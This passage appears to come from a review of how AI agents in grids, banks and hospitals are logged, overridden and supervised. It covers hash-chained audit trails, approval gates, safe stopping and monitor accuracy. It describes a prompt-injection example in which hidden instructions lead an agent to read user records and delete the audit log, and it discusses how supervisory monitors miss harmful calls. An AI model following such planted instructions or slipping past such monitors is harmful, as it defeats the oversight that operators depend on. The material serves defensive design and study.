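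Claims about many actions are easier to disprove than to prove. One unapproved study refutes the claim that every study in March had prior approval. To support the claim, the auditor needs evidence that the record includes every study that ran. Zhao and colleagues therefore propose that institutions specify four things before anyone looks at the records: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict.

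Rules about meaning, such as a ban on disclosing anything that could identify a customer, remain largely outside this theory.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, turn similar questions into a format for individual events. Their prototype records:

- the action that the model proposed
- the rules that software checked, their version and the result
- any human approval, including who gave it and what prompt that person saw
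- the exact command that ran
- its effects, such as a returned value or an error
- the sources and earlier outputs that the agent used, and whether it was working in a test or live environment
- the versions of the agent's software and tools
- who delegated the task, and with what authority

Separate entries for the proposed action and the executed command let an auditor detect a change between the two. Labelled fields also make records easier to search. In tests on synthetic data, structured searches for rule checks or delegated tasks returned only relevant results, while under 8 per cent of the results from searches of unstructured text were relevant.

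*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites compliance guidance that software should create each record when the event happens, instead of reconstructing it when the task ends. An enforcement layer is well placed to do this because every request already passes through it. Nian and colleagues report that their enforcement software, Aegis, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds to a tool call while checking the request and writing a signed record.

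### How a hash chain reveals tampering

Even a record with every necessary field is weak evidence if somebody can change it unnoticed. Nian and colleagues define four levels of protection. Level 0 has none. Level 1 uses an append-only log, where the storage system accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone delete or reorder old ones. Level 2 links the entries in a hash chain, and level 3 adds digital signatures.

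A hash function, such as SHA-256, turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length. The same data always give the same value, and even a tiny change gives a different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 value. In a hash chain, the hash of each event also depends on the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the event, H is the hash function, and h₀ is a fixed starting value. Suppose a supervisor mistakenly approved a study of line 12, the assistant studied line 14, and someone later changes the approval to read "line 14". The hashes below are invented and shortened.

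| Event | Calculation | Stored hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| e₁: engineer requests a study of line 14 | H(h₀, e₁) | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| e₂: supervisor approves a study of line 12 | H(h₁, e₂) | a90b | 51d0 |
| e₃: twin runs the study of line 14 | H(h₂, e₃) | 3f52 | e27a |
| e₄: assistant sends the warning | H(h₃, e₄) | d846 | 08b9 |

If the person changes only the text of e₂, an auditor who recalculates its hash gets 51d0 instead of the stored a90b. If the person replaces that stored hash too, the check fails at e₃, because e₃'s stored hash was calculated from e₂'s old one. To hide the change, the person has to replace the hashes of e₂, e₃ and e₄.

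The rewritten chain is then consistent throughout. An auditor can detect the fraud only by comparing its last hash, 08b9, with a copy of the original hash, d846, kept where the person could not reach it. Cutting off the end of the log is even easier. Without e₄, the first three entries still form a valid chain, so the auditor needs a copy of e₄ or its hash to discover that the record of the warning is missing.

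Ojewale and colleagues write that auditors can use the hash chain to confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the trail. To rule out truncation or a complete rewrite, however, auditors also need an independent copy of the latest hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026) acknowledges this limit. It describes an authorisation service that runs outside the agent's machine and provides a way to export the latest hash to external storage.

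Signatures add evidence of who wrote an entry. The writer signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An intruder without the private key cannot produce validly signed replacements. But an operator who controls both the log and the key can rewrite entries and sign them again. Signing an old log also does not rule out changes made before it was signed.

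### Keeping proof outside the operator's control

*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that if the operator runs the append-only log, outsiders still have to trust the operator. Agent Flight Recorder reduces this dependence by regularly publishing a small summary of the log. It groups events into batches and hashes them in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one value remains. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the final value is its root. Proving that one event belonged to a batch of 1,000 takes only about ten hashes, so an auditor can verify it without seeing the other events. The system then combines each root with the previous published value:

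Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

Mₜ is the root of the current batch, and ‖ means the software joins the two values before hashing them. If somebody removes a whole batch, the next published value no longer matches.

Bindschaedler and colleagues publish these values on a blockchain, but they consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. If the parties have agreed on an auditor in advance, a timestamping service or public log may be cheaper and simpler. They think a public blockchain is mainly useful in disputes between organisations that have not agreed on an auditor. A regulated institution usually has an external auditor or supervisor that could receive the hashes, so it will rarely need a blockchain.

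In tests, the full system detected every edit, deletion, reordering and conflicting version of the log, and raised no false alarms. It added a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. Hash chains are designed to expose these attacks, so the main new finding is the low overhead. If an intruder takes over the machine, the system still protects the history already published, but it cannot guarantee that new entries are true.

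The chained log also cannot guarantee that every event reaches the recorder, and its designers exclude completeness from their goals. An event that was never logged leaves no break in the chain. Zhao and colleagues borrow a distinction from financial auditing, which tests separately whether recorded events happened and whether the record includes every event. For the second test, an auditor needs a record that the agent does not write.

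The grid operator could compare the assistant's log with the twin's job history and the messaging system's delivery log. A study that appears only in the job history would expose a gap in the assistant's log, while one that appears only in the assistant's log might be a failed call or a fabrication. The comparison would not reveal an action that bypassed all these systems.

### The history behind the model

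A run's log may show which version of the model handled the line-failure request but not why that version was in service. Ojewale and colleagues design their audit trail to supply this history, from the training data and choice of base model through evaluation and deployment to monitoring and incidents. Each event is recorded with a time, an actor, an event type, identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, and the hashes that link it to the rest of the trail.

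Human decisions have their own event types. An approval might authorise a model for release, a risk waiver might permit a temporary exception to a control, and an attestation might confirm that testing is complete. Each event records the person or role that made the decision, the reason, and any limits on its scope. An industry could require an approval before every deployment event, so that software could check whether an organisation followed its release procedure.

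The researchers built a small Python library to show that such a trail is practical. It attaches to existing software for training and serving models, and managers can enter approvals through a command-line tool. They did not test whether investigators using the trail reach better or faster conclusions.

This trail and the one that Nian and colleagues propose cover different periods. If the hospital's assistant starts omitting follow-up appointments, the lifecycle trail can show that somebody changed its prompt template in March and who approved the change. It would not show which draft a particular doctor received or whether the doctor edited it. An auditor needs both records, with the same deployment identifier in each, to trace one patient's note back to the decision that affected it.

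When a vendor and a hospital each hold part of the history, the vendor may not want to share its logs. Ojewale and colleagues propose that the vendor publish signed references containing an event's location and identifier, the hashes of relevant files, and a few details that are safe to disclose. The hospital can then check that its records refer to the same model without seeing the vendor's training data. They caution that a complete trail would establish the order of events but not that one caused another.

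### How links between agents disappear

Order is especially poor evidence of cause when several agents work at once. Suppose the grid operator divides the assistant's work among three agents. One obtains wind forecasts, another runs studies on the twin, and a third sends messages. Each keeps an accurate, hash-chained log. At 17:40 the second agent runs two studies for different engineers, and at 17:41 the third sends one warning. The timestamps do not show which study led to the warning or whose request it served.

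*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes the same problem for permissions. Every agent in a sequence can have a valid identity even though nobody has preserved the link between the final action and the task a person authorised. The problem is worse when different organisations run the agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes joining their signed logs through a shared identity system.

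Engineers who trace requests through large web services solved a similar problem by passing identifiers from one service to the next. *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (2026) applies this method to agents, so that the log of a later event includes the identifiers of the claims and evidence that event relied on. Agent Flight Recorder instead copies the hash of the delegating agent's log entry into the receiving agent's log. In the grid example, the warning would reference one of the two studies, and that study would reference the engineer's request.

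Links can also disappear inside a single agent. During a long task, the software around the model may summarise earlier parts of the conversation to save space. If an engineer said not to contact the neighbour before 18:00 and the summary omitted this, a log of tool calls would show a message to the neighbour at 17:41 but not how the instruction was lost. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) proposes a record at every point where information moves, including summaries, memory and delegation. Each record identifies the information that went in and the information that came out.

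They tested the design by inserting faults into 120 runs. With all the records, software working backwards from the failure identified the exact step where the fault began in 98.3 per cent of the runs. This fell to 48.3 per cent without the fields that link inputs to outputs, and to 16.7 per cent with only a log of tool calls. They chose both the faults and the record format, so the test favours their design, but it shows how much can depend on a few linking fields.

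Reconstructing lost links afterwards is much less reliable. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides statistical signals in the text each agent writes, so that an auditor can later estimate which agent wrote which part. With all agent identifiers removed, it reached an attribution rate of 21.5 to 24.5 per cent, compared with at most 4.2 per cent for other methods. The method must be in place before the run, and it cannot recover an approval that nobody recorded or repair an altered log.

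Even perfect links may not show who was responsible. Shah and Kathrotia cite an analysis of teams of people and agents. It found that once a team's combined autonomy passes a certain threshold and its members' actions form a feedback loop, no method of assigning responsibility can satisfy four basic requirements at once.

### Whether to record the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers disagree about whether an audit trail should include it. Some guidance recommends logging it, including any plans the model rejected. This can help an investigator find a mistake quickly. For example, if an engineer typed "line 14" and the model wrote about line 41 in its reasoning, the investigator can see that the model misread the instruction.

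A model's stated reasoning may not reflect what drove its action. Ojewale and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Turpin and colleagues on unfaithful explanations, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Shah and Kathrotia have the surrounding software write every audit record, because the model's own account of what it read or why it acted may be wrong. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave raw reasoning out of the record because, they argue, its form varies between models, it can expose private or proprietary information, and a provider's contract may forbid customers to log it.

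Both sides have a point, and an institution can accommodate them by storing the reasoning as an output of the model, not as an explanation of its behaviour. The entry then proves that the model produced those words at that time, but no rule should depend on the words being true. An auditor cannot confirm from the assistant's reasoning alone that it considered the neighbouring grid's limits. A rule requiring the assistant to retrieve those limits before sending a warning is better, because an auditor can check compliance in the tool log.

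The record must include the model's stated reasoning if the engineer read it before approving the warning or if the software passed it to another agent. The reasoning then formed part of the basis for the engineer's decision or was an input to the other agent's work, so an auditor needs the text even if it misdescribes how the model reached its answer.

Records of inputs have a similar limitation. They can show that a wind forecast was available to the model when it chose a tool, but not that the forecast influenced the choice.

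### Privacy and retention

Comprehensive logs can conflict with data minimisation, the principle that an organisation should hold no more personal data than it needs. Nian and colleagues recognise this conflict but do not resolve it. The conflict is probably modest for the grid assistant, whose records mostly concern equipment. For the hospital's assistant, a full log would amount to a second set of medical records. Logs can also affect staff privacy, since a record of approvals can reveal how long each engineer takes over every decision. Ojewale and colleagues warn against using such logs to justify surveillance and recommend recording every access to them.

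Different readers need different details. Shi and DiFranzo propose separate views for developers, operators, auditors, users and other affected people, all linked to the same action identifier. For example, a patient could see who was responsible for a note and how to correct it without seeing the clinic's other activity.

Encryption can enforce such limits. Agent Flight Recorder encrypts the full content of each event and stores it separately from the hash chain. Each event has its own key, so the operator can give an auditor access to three events out of a thousand. But the software derives these keys from a single batch key, so if a court compels the operator to hand over that key, every event in the batch becomes readable.

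Deleting an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain. *aiAuthZ* instead erases the entry's encrypted content but keeps the entry, its hashes and the recorded decision, so auditors can still verify the chain. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) likewise requires any retention policy to preserve enough of the chain for verification.

When a rule depends on an erased field, an audit is still as limited as if nobody had recorded that field. Suppose the bank erases a customer's conversation with its mortgage assistant after six months. An auditor could confirm that the conversation took place, but could not tell from the bank's records whether the assistant recommended an unsuitable product. If the customer had kept an exact copy, the auditor could check it against the remaining hash. An institution therefore needs to set each field's retention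 period according to how long somebody might still bring a complaint that depends on it.

Hashes do not always protect privacy. Someone can identify a customer from the hash of an account number by hashing every possible number until one matches. For sensitive identifiers, Shah and Kathrotia suggest keyed hashes, which nobody can calculate without a secret key.

Deletion is harder still when an agent has long-term memory. If the agent saves information from a conversation and uses it months later, an auditor may need the original conversation to explain the later action. Shah and Kathrotia would keep the relevant parts of the conversation for as long as the memory exists. An institution that wants to delete conversations sooner would have to delete the memories too, or accept that it cannot trace some later actions to their source.

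## Designs for override and for supervisory agents

The earlier an override comes, the more it can achieve. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* identifies seven points in each cycle of an agent's work, from forming a plan to sealing the audit record. At the fifth, action commit, a tool call leaves the agent's software and starts to affect something outside it. This is the last point at which software can block the call.

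### Five ways for a person to intervene

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, designed an enforcement layer for agents that control robots. Its five modes of human authority range from approval before an action to review after it. The interface shows the person the current action, its context, the risk and why the software raised the case, and it records every intervention. The table applies the five modes to the grid assistant, assuming the operator also lets it open and close switches.

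| Mode | What the engineer sees | What the record needs | State of the system afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval required | The exact command, the study behind it and the risk | The proposal, the screen contents, the engineer's name and decision | Unchanged until the engineer consents |
| Approval on escalation | The same, plus the reason the software flagged this case | Also the rule or score behind the flag, and the cases that passed without one | The flagged action waits; the others have gone ahead |
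| Interruption | Live progress and alarms | The time of the stop and the steps finished by then | Possibly halfway through a task |
| Takeover | The state of the equipment and the controls for it | The moment control changed hands, and who issued each later command | The engineer is in control and the assistant can issue no commands |
| Review only | The finished action and its effects | The verdict, any correction, and any effects that remain | The effects stand unless somebody reverses them |

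Approval before execution gives the person the most power, because nothing has happened yet. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes Aegis, enforcement software with this kind of gate. When Aegis holds a risky tool call, the whole agent stops, so no tools run and the model generates nothing more. A reviewer sees the tool's name, its full inputs and the warning signs, then allows or blocks the call. The agent's software checks for an answer every two seconds, for up to five minutes.

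Freezing the agent while it waits for approval prevents it from trying another route, but the grid keeps changing. A study that justified a switching action at 17:40 may no longer justify it at 17:45, so approvals need an expiry time. The institution also has to decide how to treat a request that nobody answers. Treating it as refused is usually right for a payment, but may be wrong for a warning that a neighbouring operator needs within minutes.

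A gate can do more than approve or block an action. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* lists six interventions. Pausing suspends the task until a condition is met, escalating suspends it until a higher authority decides, and deferring suspends it until an event that must occur by a deadline. Narrowing lets the agent continue with fewer permissions, and modifying lets it continue with a changed action, such as a slower robot movement. Rollback returns the agent to an earlier checkpoint and tries to undo what it has done since. When an action is modified, the log needs separate entries for the proposed and executed actions, because the agent receives the changed action "as if it had been the original".

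Escalation saves reviewers' time by sending them only the risky cases, but it relies on software to pick those cases. If the software rates a dangerous command as routine, nobody sees the command until something goes wrong. An institution can estimate how often this happens by having people review a random sample of the actions the software did not escalate.

Qin and colleagues tested their gate in simulation. It blocked every high-risk request that lacked approval, while a version of the system without the gate let them all through. The simulation drew the approvals at random, so the result shows that the gate enforces the decisions it receives. Testing whether people decide well would require experiments with people.

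An action can be interrupted only if something detects a problem after it has started. In the same simulation, systems that checked actions only beforehand detected none of the violations that arose during execution, such as excessive force or a person entering the robot's workspace. The proposed system detected 61.3 per cent, but that figure mostly reflects an assumption, because the researchers had set the average chance of detection at 60 per cent. The test supports having a monitor during execution but gives little evidence of how well one would work on a real robot. Detection was worst for people coming close to the robot, at 24.8 per cent, because the monitor checked for this only in the setting meant for shared workspaces.

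Takeover goes further than interruption because the engineer must then run the process. The software has to revoke the agent's authority first, or the engineer and the agent may send conflicting commands. The engineer also needs to know which steps are complete, which commands are still in transit, and what the agent's goal was, because she is taking over an unfinished job that is already going badly.

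Reviewers can reverse some of an agent's completed actions if the designers have prepared for it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* borrows database engineering's saga pattern, which pairs each step of a long task with a step that compensates for it. If an agent reserves stock, charges a customer and books a courier, the software can cancel the courier, refund the customer and release the stock. Compensation does not always restore the original situation. A refund does not cancel the overdraft fee that the charge caused, and nobody can unsend an email. The architecture therefore sorts actions in advance into compensable, partly compensable and non-compensable, and requires explicit permission for the last group.

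Reversal is harder when several agents work on the same records, because undoing one agent's change may disrupt work that another has built on it. Physical actions can also be hard to reverse. In the robot simulation, rollback succeeded in only 53.3 per cent of cases, partly because some of the robot's functions could not be undone.

### The time condition

An intervention after action commit works only if it is fast enough. Four things have to happen before the harm becomes irreversible: somebody or something detects the problem, a person understands it, the person decides what to do, and the correction takes effect. If T is the time between the agent's command and irreversible harm, the condition is:

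t(detection) + t(understanding) + t(decision) + t(actuation) < T

Suppose a bank's agent sends a payment to a fraudster's account. If the payment is instant, the bank can no longer recover the money after ten seconds. The bank could instead hold payments to new recipients for thirty minutes. In the grid example, the assistant opens a switch to relieve one line and overloads another. After twelve minutes, automatic protection disconnects the overloaded line and customers lose power. The numbers in both examples are invented.

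| | Instant payment | Payment with a 30-minute hold | Grid, quiet shift | Grid, busy shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 20 s | 20 s | 30 s | 30 s |
| Understanding | 4 min | 4 min | 4 min | 9 min |
| Decision | 1 min | 1 min | 2 min | 2 min |
| Actuation | 10 s | 10 s | 1 min 30 s | 1 min 30 s |
| Total | 5 min 30 s | 5 min 30 s | 8 min | 13 min |
| Time to irreversible harm (T) | 10 s | 30 min 10 s | 12 min | 12 min |
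| Margin | −5 min 20 s | 24 min 40 s | 4 min | −1 min |

The bank's analyst is equally quick in both payment cases. The hold makes the override possible by increasing T, but it also delays legitimate payments. Without the hold, even an analyst who understood and decided instantly would be too late, because detection alone takes longer than ten seconds. An approval gate has a similar effect, since T does not start until the reviewer consents.

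In the grid example, the margin depends on how busy the engineer is. If one shift in five is busy, the total time averages nine minutes, well below twelve, but the override still fails one time in five. Designers should therefore test the condition against slow cases, including night shifts and several simultaneous alarms.

Unreliable detection also uses up time. Qin and colleagues point out that a violation which persists gives a monitor several chances to notice it. If each check has a probability s of success and the checks are independent, the chance of detection within k checks is:

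1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

If each check has a 0.6 chance of catching a violation (s = 0.6), a monitor finds about 94 per cent of violations within three checks. With checks every 30 seconds, the third comes 90 seconds after the command, which would cut the quiet-shift margin from four minutes to three. The 94 per cent figure assumes that the checks are independent, but a monitor that lacks the right measurement, or misunderstands a certain kind of action, will miss the same problem every time.

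Some harms, such as equipment damage from a short circuit, develop in a fraction of a second. No person can intervene in time, so only automatic protection or prevention will help. An institution that lists human override as a safeguard for an action that could cause such harm is relying on a control that cannot work.

### Why stopping can be unsafe

A switching sequence shows why the AI Act requires a stop to leave the system in a safe state. To move a group of customers from one supply line to another, the assistant might first close the switch to the new line and then open the switch to the old one. If the engineer halts it between these steps, both lines stay connected, and more power may flow between them than either can carry for long. If the assistant opened the old switch first, a halt between the steps would leave the customers without electricity. A stop button that only ends the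 assistant's program would leave the sequence unfinished in this way.

Halting an agent partway through a batch of payments creates a milder version of the problem. If the agent has paid 400 of 1,000 salaries and later restarts from the beginning, it could pay those 400 people twice. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* proposes that the software save an idempotency token before each action, which is an identifier that lets the receiving system recognise and ignore a repeated request. The software would also save a checkpoint from which a person can work out what remains to be done.

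A safe state is a condition that a system can stay in without causing harm while people work out what to do. For the salary payments, this could be a frozen queue with a reliable list of completed payments. A physical process may need further action to stay safe. A robot holding a fragile object has to keep holding it or put it down, and Qin and colleagues note that robots often cannot pause safely without preserving the state of the task. The safe state can also change during a task. An open grid switch may be harmless at night but cause an overload at breakfast time.

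van Schalkwyk and Whiteley, in *Digital Twin Consortium Framework for Trustworthy AI Agent Deployment*, call for a human override, a safe shutdown and graceful degradation in every industrial agent. Graceful degradation means falling back to a simpler form of control when a more capable one fails or a person stops it. The grid operator could arrange the following levels:

- the assistant chooses and carries out switching actions
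- the assistant only makes recommendations, and engineers operate the switches
- conventional controllers keep voltages within fixed limits without the assistant
- engineers operate the grid manually with reduced power flows

Each level has to work without the ones above it. If the conventional controllers need a forecast that only the assistant supplies, they will fail when it does. Staff also need practice at the lower levels, and the operator needs rules for when to return to a higher one. The framework is a statement of principles from an industry group that promotes digital twins, and it gives no test results. Its warning about abrupt halts fits the examples above, but an operator would have to test its own fallback levels to know whether they work.

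Refusing by default can also be unsafe. An enforcement layer that blocks every uncertain payment causes customers some delay, but one that blocks an uncertain prescription may leave a patient without a medicine she urgently needs. For each action, designers need to compare the harm from acting wrongly with the harm from not acting.

### Supervision by fixed rules

Because people can examine only some of an agent's actions, most designs run automatic checks first. Aegis is a well-documented enforcement layer that Yuan and colleagues built mainly to defend against attacks such as prompt injection, in which somebody plants instructions in material the agent will read. In their example, a user asks an agent to summarise customer feedback, and a hidden instruction leads the model to request a database command that would read the users' records and then delete the audit log.

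Aegis intercepts each call before it runs. It first extracts all the text from the call's inputs, including text nested up to 32 levels deep. It then compares this text with 22 patterns in seven categories, such as database attacks, access to sensitive files and leaks of personal data. Finally, it applies the institution's own policies and allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person.

In the published test, Aegis blocked all 48 attacks, which its developers had assembled from known techniques. It raised false alarms on 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2 per cent), all of them database queries whose "or" conditions resembled an attack. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99 per cent of checks took less than 23.1 milliseconds. A language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so users would hardly notice the delay.

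The perfect score is limited evidence of how well Aegis would perform in use. A system that misses about 6 per cent of attacks could still catch all 48 in a random sample, and these 48 were not a random sample of the attacks an institution will face. The developers acknowledge that Aegis may miss new variants, and it cannot stop a call that reaches a tool without passing through the software it monitors. The false alarm rate could matter more in daily use. An institution whose agents make 10,000 harmless calls a day would get about 120 false alarms at that rate, and reviewing them at two minutes each would take about four hours.

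Aegis also improves the record by storing allowed, blocked, pending and approved calls as separate states. Nian and colleagues note that it is more reliable at identifying the component that made a call than at identifying the full chain of people and agents that delegated the task.

*AgentTrust* (2026) describes a larger set of 170 rules, which also look for seven attacks spread over several steps. On its developers' own 300 scenarios, the rules reached the right verdict in 95.0 per cent of cases but rated the risk correctly in only 73.7 per cent. The lower figure matters more where an institution uses the risk rating to decide which cases go to a person.

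No rule of this kind would catch a mistake in a valid command. If an engineer asks the assistant to open a switch on line 14 and the model enters line 41, the command contains no suspicious text and uses a permitted tool. Detecting the error requires comparing the command with the engineer's intention.

### Supervision by another AI model

A supervisory agent can attempt that comparison because it can read the engineer's request as well as the command. It is slower and less predictable than fixed rules, so many designs use it only for cases the rules do not settle. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) takes this approach. At the start of a task, before the agent has read any outside material, the software draws up a plan from the user's objective and the list of tools. Ordinary code then checks each call against the plan,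 and a reasoning model examines only the calls that the code flags. Most checks therefore need little computation and are repeatable, but the model cannot correct a mistake in a call that the code accepts.

The available measurements come mostly from security tests, and they show that catching more harmful actions usually means blocking more legitimate ones. *Parallax* (2026) tested a system that passes uncertain cases to an evaluator, feeding it 280 harmful tool calls directly. In the default configuration, the system blocked 277 of them and none of 50 legitimate calls. The evaluator misjudged the other three harmful calls. It accepted the deletion of a temporary file as low-risk, a data transfer because the destination looked plausible, and a command that lists system settings because the command only reads them. The strictest configuration blocked these three too, but also 36 per cent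 of the legitimate calls.

Agent-Sentry combines a model of normal behaviour, learned from past runs, with fixed rules and an AI reviewer for ambiguous cases. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that it stopped 94.3 per cent of otherwise successful injection attacks and allowed 95.1 per cent of harmless runs. One of its two benchmarks, AgentDojo, includes simulated banking tasks. Even at these rates, most alarms would be false if attacks were rare. If a bank had 10,000 runs a day and 10 were attacks, Agent-Sentry would stop about 9 attacks and 490 harmless runs, so about one alarm in fifty would be justified.

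*Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime*, a case study of a system where agents complete software tasks, reports an even less favourable ratio. An advisory verifier agreed with the system's rules in 1,526 of 1,548 cases (98.58 per cent), but only 2 of its 518 recommendations to block a task were correct. The counts appear to cover different sets of cases, and the data are mostly synthetic, so the figures do not predict performance in a bank or hospital. They do show why an institution should ask for the share of justified alarms as well as the overall accuracy. The developers ran the verifier in shadow mode, recording its recommendations without acting on them, and kept it advisory after seeing the results.

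Evidence from regulated sectors is thinner. Qin and colleagues cite GuardAgent, a system in which one AI agent writes checking code to protect another. It was more than 98 per cent accurate on tests of access control in healthcare. Access control questions, such as whether a nurse's role permits her to open a certain record, have comparatively clear answers, so the result is little evidence of whether a supervisory agent could recognise an unsuitable treatment or a poor mortgage recommendation.

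These figures don't measure how often a supervisor and the agent it watches make the same mistake. If each misses 10 per cent of a certain kind of error and their misses are independent, 1 per cent of those errors will get past both. If they always miss the same cases, the full 10 per cent will get past both, because the supervisor catches none of the errors the agent misses. Where the two share faulty data, giving the supervisor a separate source, such as direct measurements from the substations, could help more than giving it a better model.

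### Governing the action instead of the agent

*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes checking the facts behind an action without judging the agent's behaviour. The proposal is modelled on institutions such as pharmacies, which dispense a controlled drug on evidence that the doctor has a valid licence and that the prescription meets certain conditions, without monitoring how the doctor thinks. Under the proposal, an agent may plan as it likes but cannot carry out designated high-risk actions by itself.

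For an agent that wants to prescribe a controlled drug, the procedure has four steps:

1. The agent declares the action it intends to take. A central service, called the hub, issues a unique identifier for that action and lists the evidence it requires.
2. The agent collects signed statements, or attestations, from independent sources. These are the patient record system, a drug-interaction service and the authority that licenses prescribers.
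3. The hub checks each signature and confirms that each statement carries the right identifier and has not expired. It then applies a fixed policy to the facts.
4. If the policy permits the action, the hub carries it out or gives the agent a permission limited to that action. It stores the decision and the evidence in a tamper-evident log.

The agent carries evidence that it cannot forge because it does not have the sources' signing keys. The identifier prevents the agent from reusing an interaction check from another prescription. Human judgement can be added as another attestation. In a software release example, the policy requires approval from two reviewers as well as successful automated tests.

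Like Sprung's proposal for banking, the design lets auditors rerun a decision from stored facts, but it also requires independent parties to sign those facts. For the grid assistant, the substation system could sign the current switch positions, and the maintenance office could confirm that no crew was working on the line. Someone would then be more likely to notice a wrong line number, since the maintenance office might report a crew on line 41.

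The main weakness is that a source can sign a false statement, as the substation system would if it had a faulty sensor. Facts can also change between the check and the action. An expiry time limits this gap but does not close it, so evidence about fast-changing conditions must expire very quickly or be checked again immediately before execution. Salfeld-Nebgen also acknowledges that the hub cannot detect whether the declared action matches what the user wanted, or whether a series of permitted actions is harmful in combination. People still have to decide which actions need evidence and write a correct policy for each.

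Collecting several attestations takes time and engineering work, so the method suits prescriptions and large payments better than thousands of routine queries. Salfeld-Nebgen presents it as a complement to enforcement layers and offers a proof of concept with worked examples. No one has yet measured how many harmful actions it would prevent or how often missing evidence would delay a necessary one.

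### Who supervises the supervisor

If a second AI model checks the supervisory agent, someone still has to check the second model. The chain of checks has to end with fixed rules that people can inspect, or with a person who has the authority and information to overrule the software. Those people also need to answer to someone outside the team that runs the agents.

One precaution is to separate doing the work from accepting it. In the *Verify-Gated Completion* system, an agent can claim that its task is complete, but a separate verifier decides whether to accept the claim. The verifier can read the evidence but cannot change the work, and the software withholds acceptance if evidence is missing or ambiguous. An institution can similarly let a supervisory agent hold or escalate an action but never approve one that the rules forbid. The supervisory agent's mistakes can then delay actions but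 cannot give another agent new powers.

Rules need the same scrutiny when a model helps to write them. Aegis lets staff describe a policy in ordinary language, which a language model translates into a rule. The rule behaves predictably but may not match what the person meant. Someone should review it and test it on known cases before it takes effect. The audit trail should include the original description, the rule and the reviewer's approval.

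Shadow mode is a reasonable way to trial a new supervisory agent. Staff can compare its recorded verdicts with their own and insert harmful test cases to measure how many it misses. They need to repeat the trial whenever the supervisor's model or data changes, because good results for one version may not hold for the next. *AgentTrust* also uses 13 automated tests to confirm that the system fails safely when parts of the supervision software break.

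An engineer also has to be able to overrule a supervisory agent that blocks a necessary action. If the agent refuses a switching action while a line is overheating, the time condition applies to that refusal just as it would to a harmful command. The engineer needs a quick way to proceed under her own authority, and the record should show the agent's objection, her decision and what happened next.

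## A tested prototype: an assistant for a power-grid control room

The grid assistant that Mylonas and colleagues built combines several of the controls described so far, and their tests are detailed enough to separate each one's contribution. Its enforcement layer checks every tool request and supplies the numbers in the answer. The digital twin of the Greek transmission network has 35 buses (the points where lines, generators and loads connect), 46 lines and 20 loads. The twin's measurements come from the Greek operator IPTO, the European data platform ENTSO-E and a weather service.

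The prototype can do less than the assistant in the earlier examples. None of its nine tools switches a line or sends a message to a neighbouring operator. Two find and retrieve data, two handle notifications, one describes the network's layout, two run simulations and two start forecasts. The line-failure simulation and both forecasting tools count as having side effects and need approval. An unapproved action in these tests is therefore a simulation or forecast, which is much less serious than an unapproved change to the grid.

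The layer enforces four rules on every run:

- only the nine listed tools can run
- a request can use at most five steps
- no tool with side effects runs without the operator's approval
- every number in the results comes from the twin, the database or the checked inputs of the request

The researchers base the approval rule on the AI Act's human oversight duties and on control-room practice, in which certified operators make switching decisions. The rule is stricter than Article 14 of the Act.

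### One request, check by check

Suppose an engineer asks what would have happened if line 14 had failed at 18:00 yesterday. The request passes through these stages:

1. The model can produce only two kinds of output, a tool request or a final answer, both in a fixed format. The layer parses the output as data and never runs it as code. If parsing fails, the engineer gets a standard error reply.
2. The layer looks for the requested tool on its whitelist, the list of nine permitted tools. A request for any other tool stops here.
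3. It compares the inputs with a schema, which defines what each tool accepts. An impossible time such as 25:00 fails this check. If the model has entered line 41 by mistake, the request passes, because line 41 exists too.
4. It filters out exact repeats of a call that the model has already made while handling the same request.
5. Because the line-failure study has side effects, the layer holds it and shows the engineer an approval prompt.
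6. After the engineer approves, the twin removes line 14 and recalculates the power flows. If the calculation does not reach a solution, the layer reports the study as unavailable, so that nobody mistakes a failed calculation for one that found no problems.
7. Fixed code reduces the raw output to a short summary, such as the number of voltage violations and the most heavily loaded line. It gives each value a label (F1, F2 and so on) tied to its variable, unit, time and source.
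8. When the model writes an answer, it must cite these labels instead of typing numbers. The layer replaces each label with the stored value. If the model has typed a number itself or cited a label that does not exist, the layer withholds the model's text and delivers the summary instead.
9. The layer logs every call, refusal, approval and answer, along with the checked inputs, the status, the duration, the summary and the raw output.

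Every answer ends with a list of the values it cites and the tool and inputs that produced them. An engineer who reads this can see that the study concerned line 41.

For measurement requests, the layer also counts the readings in the requested period. If fewer than half of the expected readings are present, it replaces the answer with a notice that the data are incomplete.

These checks protect numbers but not the words around them, which the model still writes. The model could describe a line at 98 per cent of its limit as comfortably loaded, and the output check would let the sentence through.

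### What the approval token covers

When the layer holds a call, it issues a token, a code that authorises that call once. The token is valid only for one user, one session, one tool and one set of checked inputs. So the engineer's approval of a study of line 14 cannot start a study of line 41 or a forecast, and nobody can use it from another account or conversation. By default the token expires after 300 seconds. All the server's processes share one record of used tokens, so two simultaneous attempts to use the same token cannot both succeed.

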